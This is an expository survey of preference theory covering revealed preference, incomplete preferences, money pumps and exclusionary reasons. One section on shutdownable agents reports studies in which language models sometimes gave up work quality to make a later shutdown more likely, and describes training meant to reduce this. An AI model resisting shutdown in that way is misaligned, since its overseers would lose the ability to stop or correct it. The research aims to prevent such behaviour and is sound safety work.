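All these conclusions depend on an assumption about how choices can depart from preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They are thinking of AI systems that infer people's goals from behaviour in order to help them.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows her policy π completely, all he can say is that p(R) = π. Every reward function satisfies this equation for some planner, since one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. Three simple pairs fit anybody:

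- She wants nothing in particular and just behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails.

The second pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Nia does and 0 to everything else, like the utility function that fits all of Tom's choices. According to the third pair, she hates Cardiff but always fails to avoid it.

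Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. A program for any of the three pairs needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation also has to specify which acts were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it describes a person with opposite goals and the same behaviour, and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The true explanation could be the shortest in a specially designed language, but only someone who already knew that explanation could design one.

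An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. Many systems assume that people usually choose what is better for them and otherwise err at random. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because a person who keeps making the same mistake will seem to prefer it. Other researchers model a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate it together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another irrational all the time and often agree on these judgments, which suggests that they share many of the necessary assumptions.

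This result is no reason to prefer a bare utility function to a thick model. Someone who infers a utility function from choices and takes it to describe what the agent wants is also assuming something about the planner, namely that it makes no mistakes.

### The dispute over mental states

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended relying on choice data in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that standard economic models aren't about the brain, so findings about the brain can't refute them. They also argued that economists may add psychological ideas to their models, but have to show what difference these make to choices. Their own model of temptation does this. Someone who chooses a restaurant that serves only salad over one that also serves cake reveals that the cake would tempt her.

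The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a version of revealed preference without denying that people have minds. She takes preferences in economics to be facts about what an agent does or would choose. This lets economists leave open whether taste, habit or principle produced the choice. She also doubts that the preferences in decision theory could be ordinary mental states. Someone might drink coffee one morning and tea the next, to keep calm before an important meeting. To find a preference that stays constant, the theorist has to describe each drink together with everything that matters about the situation. Thoma thinks people have no mental attitudes to options described in such detail.

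The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks a preference is a mental ranking of alternatives that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. His main argument is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example he borrows from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. Thoma can answer that Tony chose from a menu of restaurants that didn't include Pizza Vesuvio. Hausman replies that an observer then can't see what was on the menu, and can't work out what Tony believed without assuming something about what he wanted.

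Hausman also points out that voters choose how to vote but not who wins, although their preferences about who wins explain their votes. He thinks economists can often take preferences as given, and he doesn't conclude that they need a full psychology. He concedes that his account covers only people, although committees, animals and robots can also be disposed to choose one thing over another.

Dietrich and List think economists may posit mental states if the best explanation of behaviour requires them. They observe that a teacher explains little about her career by saying she preferred teaching to banking, and explains more if she mentions the value of helping children learn.

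Tom may switch to Bangkok when the travel agent points it out if he had overlooked it on the full menu, but he won't if he had seen it and couldn't justify choosing it. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this experiment, since its result is a choice, but a researcher would be unlikely to think of running it without a hypothesis about Tom's mental states. Such hypotheses are most useful to choice theorists as a source of predictions about choices that nobody has yet observed.

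### Asking for reasons

The travel agent could also ask Tom whether he saw Bangkok on the list. Asking is easier than running an experiment, and the answer can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because speaking is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly.

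People don't always know the reasons for their own choices. In 1908, the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones used the word "rationalisation" for an explanation people invent because they feel they must have one. Psychologists now call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that played no part in what they did. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any influence.

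In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. In most cases, the participants didn't notice. They then explained why they had chosen this face, sometimes mentioning features that the face they had originally chosen didn't have.

Neither experiment shows that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to choose one pair over another, and they had little cause to suspect that position mattered. Nia has much better grounds for saying that she is going to Cardiff for her grandfather's birthday. An observer can still treat her answer as a hypothesis and test it. If the family moves the party to another week and she still goes in the original week, the birthday probably wasn't her only reason, and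 it may not have been a reason at all.

Even an invented reason can help predict what someone will do. A participant in Snyder's experiment who says she sat alone, and not with the person in the wheelchair, because she wanted to see the other film may be wrong about her motive. But if Cherepanov and colleagues are right, she needed that explanation to sit alone. If both screens showed the same film, she would no longer have that explanation, and she would join the person in the wheelchair.

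## Values that do not fit on one scale

A careers adviser asks Nia whether she would rather be a teacher or a lawyer. She says she has no preference, because teaching would mean more to her and law would pay better. The adviser asks whether a slightly higher salary would make her choose law, and she says it wouldn't. This suggests that she isn't indifferent, since someone who is indifferent between two theatre seats will take whichever is a pound cheaper.

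Preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, the agent prefers neither and isn't indifferent either. No single utility function can represent such preferences. Suppose Nia prefers neither teaching nor law, and a pay rise in law doesn't change that. If the two careers had the same utility, the pay rise would make her prefer law, and if they had different utilities, she would have had a preference from the start.

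### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use cases like this one to argue that goodness itself, and not just Nia's preference, can fail to form a complete ranking. The argument has three premises:

1. Law at the higher salary is better than law at the lower salary.
2. Teaching is neither better nor worse than law at the lower salary.
3. Teaching is neither better nor worse than law at the higher salary.

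If teaching were exactly as good as law at the lower salary, law at the higher salary would be better than teaching, which contradicts the third premise. So teaching is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as law at the lower salary.

This argument is hard to reject as a claim about Nia's preferences, since she only has to report that she hasn't ranked the careers. It is weaker as a claim about which career is better, because one of them may be better without her knowing which.

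Those who accept the argument disagree about what it establishes. Joseph Raz treated insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurability, by which he meant that no comparison holds between the two options. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while other philosophers distinguish them.) On his view, reasons make both careers eligible but don't determine which to choose.

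Raz's conclusion follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), denied this and argued for a fourth relation, parity. Her best-known case compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo wouldn't change that, so they don't seem equally creative either. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a certain very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang imagined a chain of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from the bad one up to Michelangelo, and argued that such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, and since none of the three usual relations holds, they must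 be on a par.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's chain is the same kind of puzzle as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, many small steps can take us from comparable pairs to incomparable ones without our noticing the change at any step.

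In "Incommensurateness Is Vagueness", a chapter in a volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome says he thinks vagueness explains the original cases as well. If the lawyer's salary rises pound by pound, from a level at which teaching is clearly better to one at which law is, it passes through a zone where neither seems better, and the zone's edges aren't sharp. Broome relies on the principle that if teaching definitely isn't better than law, and it isn't false that law is better than teaching, then law is better. Suppose that neither career is better in the zone and that its edges are blurred. Near the top edge, teaching definitely isn't better and it is unclear whether law is. The principle then implies that law is better there, which contradicts its being unclear. A zone in which neither career is better therefore can't have blurred edges. Since there plainly is some blurring,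 Broome concludes that it is vague throughout the zone which career is better. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle.

Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness. She replies that hard choices and borderline cases feel different once someone settles them by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can agree to call him bald and nothing remains to discuss. But if Nia decreed that law was the better career, she would still face the question of how the two careers compare.

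### A set of utility functions

Economists can model Nia's preferences without settling this dispute. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" to treat completeness as a valid idealisation. Robert Aumann, who developed the first systematic theory without completeness in 1962, found the assumption "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He showed that a single utility function can still assign x a higher utility than y whenever the agent prefers x to y, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference.

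A set of utility functions avoids this loss of information. If U is the set, then

> x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The agent prefers x to y if every utility function in the set U ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks it higher. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that such a set exists for preferences over lotteries, with each function ranking lotteries by expected utility, if the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Completeness is the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions that they dropped entirely.

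Suppose Nia scores each career on meaning and pay and takes a weighted sum, but can't decide whether to weight meaning at 0.7 and pay at 0.3, or the other way round.

| Career | Meaning | Pay | Total if meaning weighs 0.7 | Total if pay weighs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Better-paid lawyer | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Both weightings rank the better-paid lawyer above the other lawyer, so Nia prefers a rise to no rise. But they rank teaching and law in opposite orders, both before and after the rise. A larger change can produce the same order on both. If the teacher's pay score rose from 2 to 6, teaching would score higher on both weightings, by 7.4 to 3.8 and by 6.6 to 6.2. Adding every weighting between the two to the set would not change Nia's preferences, because whenever the original two rank a pair of options the same way, so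 does every weighting between them.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets a set of utility functions as a family of complete rankings that must be unanimous. The rankings can be those of several people, such as a committee, or the points of view of one person who is undecided between them.

Wlodek Rabinowicz used a similar structure to define parity. His set contains the preference rankings that a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. They are on a par if one permissible ranking puts the first higher and another puts the second higher. On this definition, Nia may prefer teaching and Tom may prefer law without either making a mistake, and each may have complete preferences. Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable"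 for pairs that nobody may rank at all.

Incomplete preferences are harder to demonstrate from real people's choices. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used an experiment to identify which choices are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences under uncertainty. Choices outside that range indicate that the participant can't rank the alternatives. When participants violated expected utility theory, even flexible models with complete preferences often couldn't explain their choices. Some people also randomise deliberately, which the researchers attribute to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. An observer therefore can't assume that someone who tosses a coin is indifferent.

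### Choosing without a ranking

Nia still has to choose a career. The most permissive rule allows any option that isn't worse than another available one, so it allows both teaching and law. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best on at least one of the rankings the agent takes seriously.

The two rules disagree when there is a compromise option. Suppose Nia could also join the civil service, which scores 4.5 for both meaning and pay, and therefore 4.5 overall on any weighting. It scores higher than teaching if pay weighs more and higher than law if meaning weighs more, so it isn't worse than either, and the permissive rule allows it. Levi's rule excludes it because on every weighting either teaching or law scores at least 5.

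Levi's rule has some merit here. If Nia tossed a coin between teaching and law, her expected total would be 5 on both weightings, so she prefers the toss to the civil service. But the rule requires more information than her preferences contain. If the civil service scored 5.5 on both meaning and pay, it would be best when the two are weighted equally, but not on either original weighting. Whether Levi's rule allows it would then depend on whether the set includes the intermediate weightings, even though including them makes no difference to her preferences.

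Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them rather than just pick it. On this view, if Nia commits to teaching, she gains a reason to teach that she didn't have before, and the commitment is part of what makes her the person she is. In the model, her commitment would remove the weightings that favour law from the set. We can't tell from the set whether she committed or just drifted into teacher training, because both lead to the same choice on the day. They may lead to different choices later, for example if a law firm makes her a second offer and she would turn it down only if she had committed. Chang's idea has influenced methods for asking people about their values.

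### Sealed envelopes

Nia prefers the coin toss to joining the civil service, yet the toss can only make her a teacher or a lawyer, and she prefers neither of those careers to the civil service. She therefore violates a condition called Negative Dominance, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, they can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. The paper recommends giving up independence, which would also mean giving up the model with a set of expected utilities.

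Caspar Hare devised another puzzle in *Take the Sugar* (2010). In a version with Nia's careers, a recruiter flips a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes gets an offer to teach and which gets an offer to practise law. The recruiter then adds a point of pay, the "sugar", to the offer in the left envelope.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Teacher, pay 3 | Lawyer, pay 9 |
| Right envelope | Lawyer, pay 8 | Teacher, pay 2 |

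There is a good argument for taking the left envelope. Both envelopes give her an even chance of each career, and the left one pays more. Its expected total is 5.3 if meaning weighs more and 5.7 if pay does, while the right envelope's is 5 either way. Since the left envelope has the higher expected total on every weighting, both the permissive rule and Levi's rule require her to take it.

But Nia can also reason by cases. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between a teacher on 3 and a lawyer on 8. If it landed tails, she is choosing between a lawyer on 9 and a teacher on 2. She has no preference in either case. She knows she wouldn't mind which envelope she took if she saw the coin, so it is odd that she must take the left one because she can't see it. If she applies the permissive rule to each case separately, she may take either envelope.

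Hare argued for taking the sweetened envelope, the left one. The objection is that Nia will receive an actual career, not a set of chances, and even someone who knew what each envelope held could not tell her, on the basis of her own preferences, that the left one was better. These two lines of reasoning cannot conflict when preferences are complete. If Nia had settled on either weighting beforehand, she would have preferred the left envelope in one of the two cases by more than she preferred the right one in the other.

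### Four offers and a smaller salary

Incomplete preferences also expose an agent to money pumps, though less straightforwardly than cyclic preferences do. Suppose Nia has an offer for a law job with a pay score of 9. She can swap it for a teaching job with a score of 2, and then swap that for a law job with a score of 8. She has no preference against either swap. If she makes both, she loses a point of pay and gains nothing in return.

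An exploiter couldn't rely on this, because she might keep the teaching job. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) nevertheless argues that she would be irrational to make the first swap, because it may lead to something worse than what she has and can't lead to anything she prefers. He argues that the second swap can't be the mistake, because the job that pays 9 is no longer available by then and, like any other sunk cost, it shouldn't affect her choice.

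A cautious Nia therefore declines the first swap. Gustafsson then builds a second scheme that exploits her caution. Nia again holds the law job that pays 9 and receives up to four offers, one at a time. The scheme ends when she accepts an offer, and if she declines them all, she keeps her job. She knows all this in advance.

| Offer | She can swap her job for |
|---|---|
| First | Law, pay 8 |
| Second | Law, pay 7 |
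| Third | Teaching, pay 2 |
| Fourth | Teaching, pay 1 |

She works backwards from the last offer. At the fourth, she has no preference between law at 9 and teaching at 1, so she might choose either. If she declines the third, she might therefore end up teaching at 1, which is worse than teaching at 2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to teaching at 2. Out of caution, she would accept the third offer.

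At the second offer, then, she would in effect be choosing between law at 7 and teaching at 2. She has no preference between these, so she might choose either. If she declines the first offer, she might end up with law at 7, which is worse than law at 8, or with teaching at 2, which she doesn't prefer to law at 8. So she accepts the first offer and ends up with law at 8, when she could have kept law at 9 by declining every offer.

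The usual reply is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. Nia could resolve never to take a job that is worse than one she has turned down. By the fourth offer, she has turned down teaching at 2, so she can't accept teaching at 1 and keeps law at 9. She therefore doesn't need to be cautious at the third offer. At the second, the resolution rules out law at 7, because she has turned down law at 8. So if she declines the first offer, she can end up only with law at 9 or teaching at 2, neither of which is worse than law at 8.

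Gustafsson objects that what the agent chooses at each point should depend only on the options still open to her. At the fourth offer, her options are law at 9 and teaching at 1, and she has no preference between them, so it shouldn't matter what she turned down earlier. Rabinowicz suggested that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the sequence would be useless to her, because it would not require her to choose differently at any point.

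He also rejects the complaint that completeness requires an opinion about every conceivable pair of options. A person needs only a way to rank a pair when it comes up, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. But Nia had no way to rank two careers when her adviser asked her to compare them.

The argument is therefore a problem mainly for agents who have incomplete preferences and also ignore their past choices, and few people ignore them. Predicting Nia's choices requires knowing which jobs she has already turned down, just as predicting the polite guest's choices requires knowing what else is on the plate.

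### Machines with no preference about when they stop

Some researchers want to build artificial agents with incomplete preferences on purpose. An agent that can achieve more of its goal by running for longer has a motive to resist being shut down. If it were exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run would restore that motive, and any small improvement to the short run would give it a motive to shut itself down. Incomplete preferences, like Nia's, are insensitive to small improvements.

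*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory ends when the agent is shut down. A POST agent that wants to make paperclips would prefer a week that produces a thousand paperclips to one that produces ten, but it would have no preference between any week and any year. Nia's preferences are less extreme, because a large enough pay rise for teachers would settle her choice, while no number of extra paperclips would give the POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

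Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He proves that POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), together with other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent then behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give up anything to delay shutdown. Thornley replies to the money-pump objection that engineers only need resolute choice to be possible, whether or not it is rational.

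Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to produce such agents. The agent goes through the same environment repeatedly without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. On run i, its reward is

> λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the best possible score for a run of that length, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent can choose between a short and a long run. If it chose the short run on its first two attempts, a perfect third run earns 0.9 if it is short and about 1.11 if it is long. Since it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose at random. Simple agents that collected coins on a grid learned to do this while still collecting coins effectively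 in runs of either length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks on grids and to language models. They found that their early results for language models depended partly on the order of the options, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and random orders. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, dated October 2026, reports on four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. It measures neutrality by the entropy of a model's choices between two shutdown times, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Models scored at most 0.06 after conventional training and between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with the new reward. For a given shutdown time, the models almost always chose the better of two pieces of work.

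In a harder test, the models chose between lotteries, which they hadn't seen in training. In one question, a model will probably be shut down early. It can spend effort on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, but this lowers the quality of its work by two points no matter when shutdown comes. The script raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. With the new reward, the share of answers in which a model gave up quality to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with conventional training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was less to gain. This is evidence that the training generalises, but the models were far less neutral than the agent in Thornley's proof, which is completely neutral. They were also answering questions about imaginary tasks, which is very different from resisting a real shutdown.

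In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent has time to collect one coin, but can press a button that gives it time to collect two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral one presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one here, because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. It is hard to see how they could avoid this loss of usefulness, since an agent that reliably pressed the button would prefer the longer run and might also resist shutdown.

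Thorstad also doubts that this loss of usefulness is necessary. He compares AI agents to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent asked to shut down may infer that carrying on would be dangerous, or may care about respecting the request. The theorems used to predict resistance don't account for such requests. Thornley wouldn't deny that a well-trained agent might respond this way. He offers POST as a third line of defence, for cases in which developers have tried and failed to make an agent share their aims or dislike resisting shutdown. How much usefulness is worth giving up for POST depends on how often those attempts fail.

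Thornley credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with suggesting that designers could use the same conditions wherever they want an agent to have preferences within each context but none between contexts. A system that books travel and edits documents could then rank itineraries and rank drafts without having a preference about whether to accept a worse draft in exchange for a better itinerary.

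## Reasons that defeat or exclude other reasons

Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The boy would get an excellent education there, but the fees are high, and Colin fears that choosing the school would undermine his support for public education. He has also promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's schooling only on the boy's interests. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz invented this case to show that some reasons aren't weighed against others. Colin's promise instead excludes the fees and his concern about public education from the decision.

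Raz called such a promise an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Colin may still think about the fees, but he mustn't base his decision on them. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) analyses rules in the same way. A rule gives people a reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. He also uses exclusionary reasons to explain orders and decisions.

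### Could the promise just be very heavy?

Suppose the boy's education counts 5 points in favour of the private school, and the fees and the politics together count 7 against. The sum is −2, so without the promise Colin should choose the state school. With the promise, only the 5 points remain, so he should choose the private one.

A modeller could get the same result by giving the promise at least 3 points in favour of the private school, but Colin promised nothing about which school to choose. If the state school were better for the boy, and the private school attracted Colin only because his boss's children go there, the same promise would favour the state school.

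The modeller can fix this by giving the points to whichever school is better for the boy, and can make the number very large, say 100. But if the fees, which are the excluded reason, rise until they count 120 points against the private school, the sum favours the state school again, although Colin made no exception for high fees. The bonus for keeping Nia's family rule failed in the same way once Bangkok became enjoyable enough.

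If a promise had infinite weight, it would outweigh the fees however high they rose, but then nothing could outweigh a promise. *The point of exclusionary reasons* (Heuer, 2023) describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but whose elderly relative then urgently needs help. The relative's need may defeat the promise, so an obligation needn't be an especially strong reason. Raz holds that some obligations are "protected" reasons, meaning ordinary reasons that come with an exclusionary reason.

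Suppose the lunch promise excludes reasons of enjoyment but not the needs of relatives. A concert that day is worth 8 points, and helping a relative is worth 5. Without exclusion, the promise would need a weight above 8 to beat the concert and below 5 to give way to the relative, which is impossible. If the promise excludes the concert, it can have a weight of 3, which is enough to justify keeping it unless the relative needs help.

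A better reply for defenders of weights is to change the weight of the excluded reason and leave the promise alone. Stephen Perry, Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder have all suggested that an excluded reason is one whose weight has fallen to zero. John Horty once built a theory on a similar idea, in which a reason is excluded if its priority falls below some threshold. He gives a counterexample in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain. But if the major's order falls below the threshold, the captain's must too, because captains rank below majors.

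This refutes the threshold but not the idea of zero weight. Defenders of that idea can say that the colonel reduces the weight of the major's order to zero and leaves the captain's unchanged, so the soldier does the right thing. But the modeller then needs a rule, applied before any weighing, for which reasons get zero weight and when. Dietrich and List's theory has a similar gap. It can represent the fact that the fees are no longer among the reasons behind Colin's preference, but its ranking of combinations of reasons doesn't explain why.

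Some philosophers doubt that reasons can exclude one another. Daniel Whiting argues that we can't choose which reasons to act for, so there can't be reasons for making such a choice. Noam Gur thinks we can choose, but he also thinks it is never reasonable to ignore a valid reason completely. Raz's view at least explains why people who rightly follow a rule may regret doing so. A judge who has to impose a minimum sentence may see good reasons for leniency, and those reasons remain even though she isn't free to act on them.

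### Horty's theory of defaults

In his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty represents reasons with default rules, a device from computer science. A default X → Y allows someone who knows X to conclude Y unless something prevents it. "Birds fly" is a default, and so is "if you promised to meet someone, meet them". The theory starts from a set of facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering of the defaults, which may leave some pairs unranked.

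A scenario is any set of defaults that someone might accept. Given a scenario,

- a default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults, and those conclusions don't exclude it;
- a default is conflicted if the facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults imply that its own conclusion is false;
- a default is defeated if a triggered default with higher priority has a contrary conclusion.

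A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Roughly, Colin ought to do whatever follows from a stable scenario.

If we leave out the promise and the fees for now, Colin has two defaults. *Education* goes from "the school is good" to "send him", and *Politics* goes from "sending him would undermine public education" to "don't send him". Both premises are true, and we assume that *Politics* has priority. There are four scenarios to check.

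| Accepted | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | Neither | *Education* | *Politics* |
| *Education* | Both | *Politics* | *Education* | Nothing |
| *Politics* | Both | *Education* | *Education* | *Politics* |
| Both | Both | Both | *Education* | Nothing |

Only in the third row do the first and last columns agree, so Colin ought not to send his son.

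The promise adds a third default, *Promise*, which goes from "*Politics* isn't about the boy's welfare" to "*Politics* is out". Accepting *Politics* alone is no longer stable, because *Promise* is binding too. Accepting both isn't stable either, because *Promise* excludes *Politics*, which is then no longer triggered. Accepting *Education* and *Promise* is stable, because *Politics* is out and can't defeat *Education*, so the two defaults Colin has accepted are exactly the binding ones. None of the other five scenarios is stable, so he ought to send his son.

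*Politics* still has priority over *Education* here, but an excluded default can't defeat other defaults, so *Politics* would have lost even with a much higher priority. If Colin's wife releases him from his promise, a fourth default can exclude *Promise*. *Politics* is then triggered again, and the boy goes to the state school.

Horty treats evidence in the same way. Suppose an object looks red. If a reliable friend says it isn't, her statement rebuts the evidence of your eyes, because it supports the opposite conclusion. If you learn instead that you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, the object's looking red is no longer evidence that it is red, though you have no reason to think it isn't. The philosopher John Pollock, who drew attention to this difference in 1970, called the second kind of defeat undercutting. An antidote to the drug would undercut the undercutter, and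 you could trust your eyes again. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, regard exclusionary reasons as undercutters that apply to action.

For a scenario to be acceptable, Horty requires that it be stable and that its reasoning start from the facts. Without the second requirement, someone with a default from A to A could accept A for no reason except A itself. Some collections of reasons have no stable scenario. Suppose Eric says that he is unreliable. If we believe him, we have a reason to disregard what he says, and if we disregard it, we no longer have that reason. Unlike Pollock's own theory, Horty's gives no verdict on this case.

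Horty and Pollock also disagree about whether a weaker reason can exclude a stronger one. Pollock says it can't, but Horty allows it, since a witness who calls Eric unreliable isn't contradicting anything Eric said about birds. It would be odd, though, if a captain could cancel a major's order by telling the soldiers to ignore it. Horty tentatively suggests treating the major's order as also implying that nobody may exclude it.

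### When neither reason has priority

Nair and Horty describe someone who has promised to have a private dinner tonight with each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if she cancelled. Neither promise has priority. Whichever promise she accepts conflicts with the other, and nothing defeats the accepted one, so accepting either promise alone is stable.

Horty developed two accounts of what she ought to do. On the first, she ought to do whatever follows from at least one stable scenario, so she ought to dine with the first twin and she ought to dine with the second. On the second, she ought to do only what follows from every stable scenario, which is to dine with one twin or the other. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) argues against the second, more cautious account for norms, because it discards obligations too early. The first account explains why she owes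 an apology to whichever twin she lets down, but it doesn't help her much in deciding which twin to dine with, since it gives her two obligations she can't both meet.

Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, has the same formal problem. The priority ordering treats his case and the twins' alike, because in both cases neither reason has priority over the other. But the twins' claims are equal, whereas the student's reasons may be incomparable. A small improvement to one option, like the lawyer's pay rise, would settle the choice between the twins but might not settle the student's.

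A priority can come from a colonel's rank or from a meteorologist's reliability about the weather, but people also argue about priorities. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) gives the example of a foreigner who applies to join the army in order to get citizenship. The two sides agree on the facts and on what the constitution and a citizenship law contain, but disagree about which prevails. One side argues that the more specific law does. Horty's theory can represent this dispute because a default can have a priority as its conclusion, so the reasoner works out the priorities and the obligations together.

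### Priorities from past cases

Courts in common-law countries often establish priorities one decision at a time. Suppose Nia's grandmother decides who may miss a family birthday. She excuses a cousin, Rhys, from an eightieth birthday because he has a final exam that day. She has now ranked an exam above an eightieth birthday but hasn't set any other priorities.

Her decision binds her in some later cases. If another cousin has an exam on the day of an eightieth and can't afford the train either, she has to excuse him, since the case for him is at least as strong as it was for Rhys. But if the person turning eighty is also gravely ill, she can distinguish the new case from the old one and refuse, because she has never put an exam above a birthday and an illness together. In Dietrich and List's terms, each decision adds one comparison to the weighing relation, and nobody has to write down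 the whole ranking in advance.

Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, presented an approach of this kind for machines, which she and Horty had published the year before. It is meant as an alternative to machine learning and to writing norms out by hand in a formal language. Writing them by hand can be impractical, according to WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*, which describes a project that Horty leads with two computer scientists. With machine learning, nobody can be sure what the system has learned, and its decisions are harder to justify. The project aims to translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use.

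A precedent is clear only if it is clear which facts are relevant. *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) counts a precedent as binding if it covers everything legally relevant in the new case. Otherwise, a court may be justified in departing from it. But people can disagree about what is relevant. For example, Rhys's sister might argue that her driving test is an exam. Past decisions can also contradict each other, and Canavotto has worked separately on what later courts must do when they do.

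### A delivery robot and a drowning person

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a reinforcement learning agent that reasons with Horty's defaults and learns them from criticism. The agent must carry a package as fast as possible across a narrow bridge between two shores on a small grid. People wander around the grid and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto an occupied bridge square, it pushes the person there into the water.

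At each step, the reasoning module receives the morally relevant facts as labels on the current state, for example "a person is drowning" or "a person is on the bridge". It also needs to know which obligations clash. The designers supply, for every state, a list of the first moves that could begin a rescue and a list of those that count as waiting. If no move is on both lists, the module adds to the facts that the agent can't do both. It then checks every set of defaults for stability. (Each extra default doubles the number of sets.)

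The result is a shield, the set of moves that meet all the obligations in a stable scenario. If there are several stable scenarios, the module picks one at random. The agent then uses its ordinary training to choose among the moves in the shield, so it still tries to deliver the package quickly when more than one move is morally permitted.

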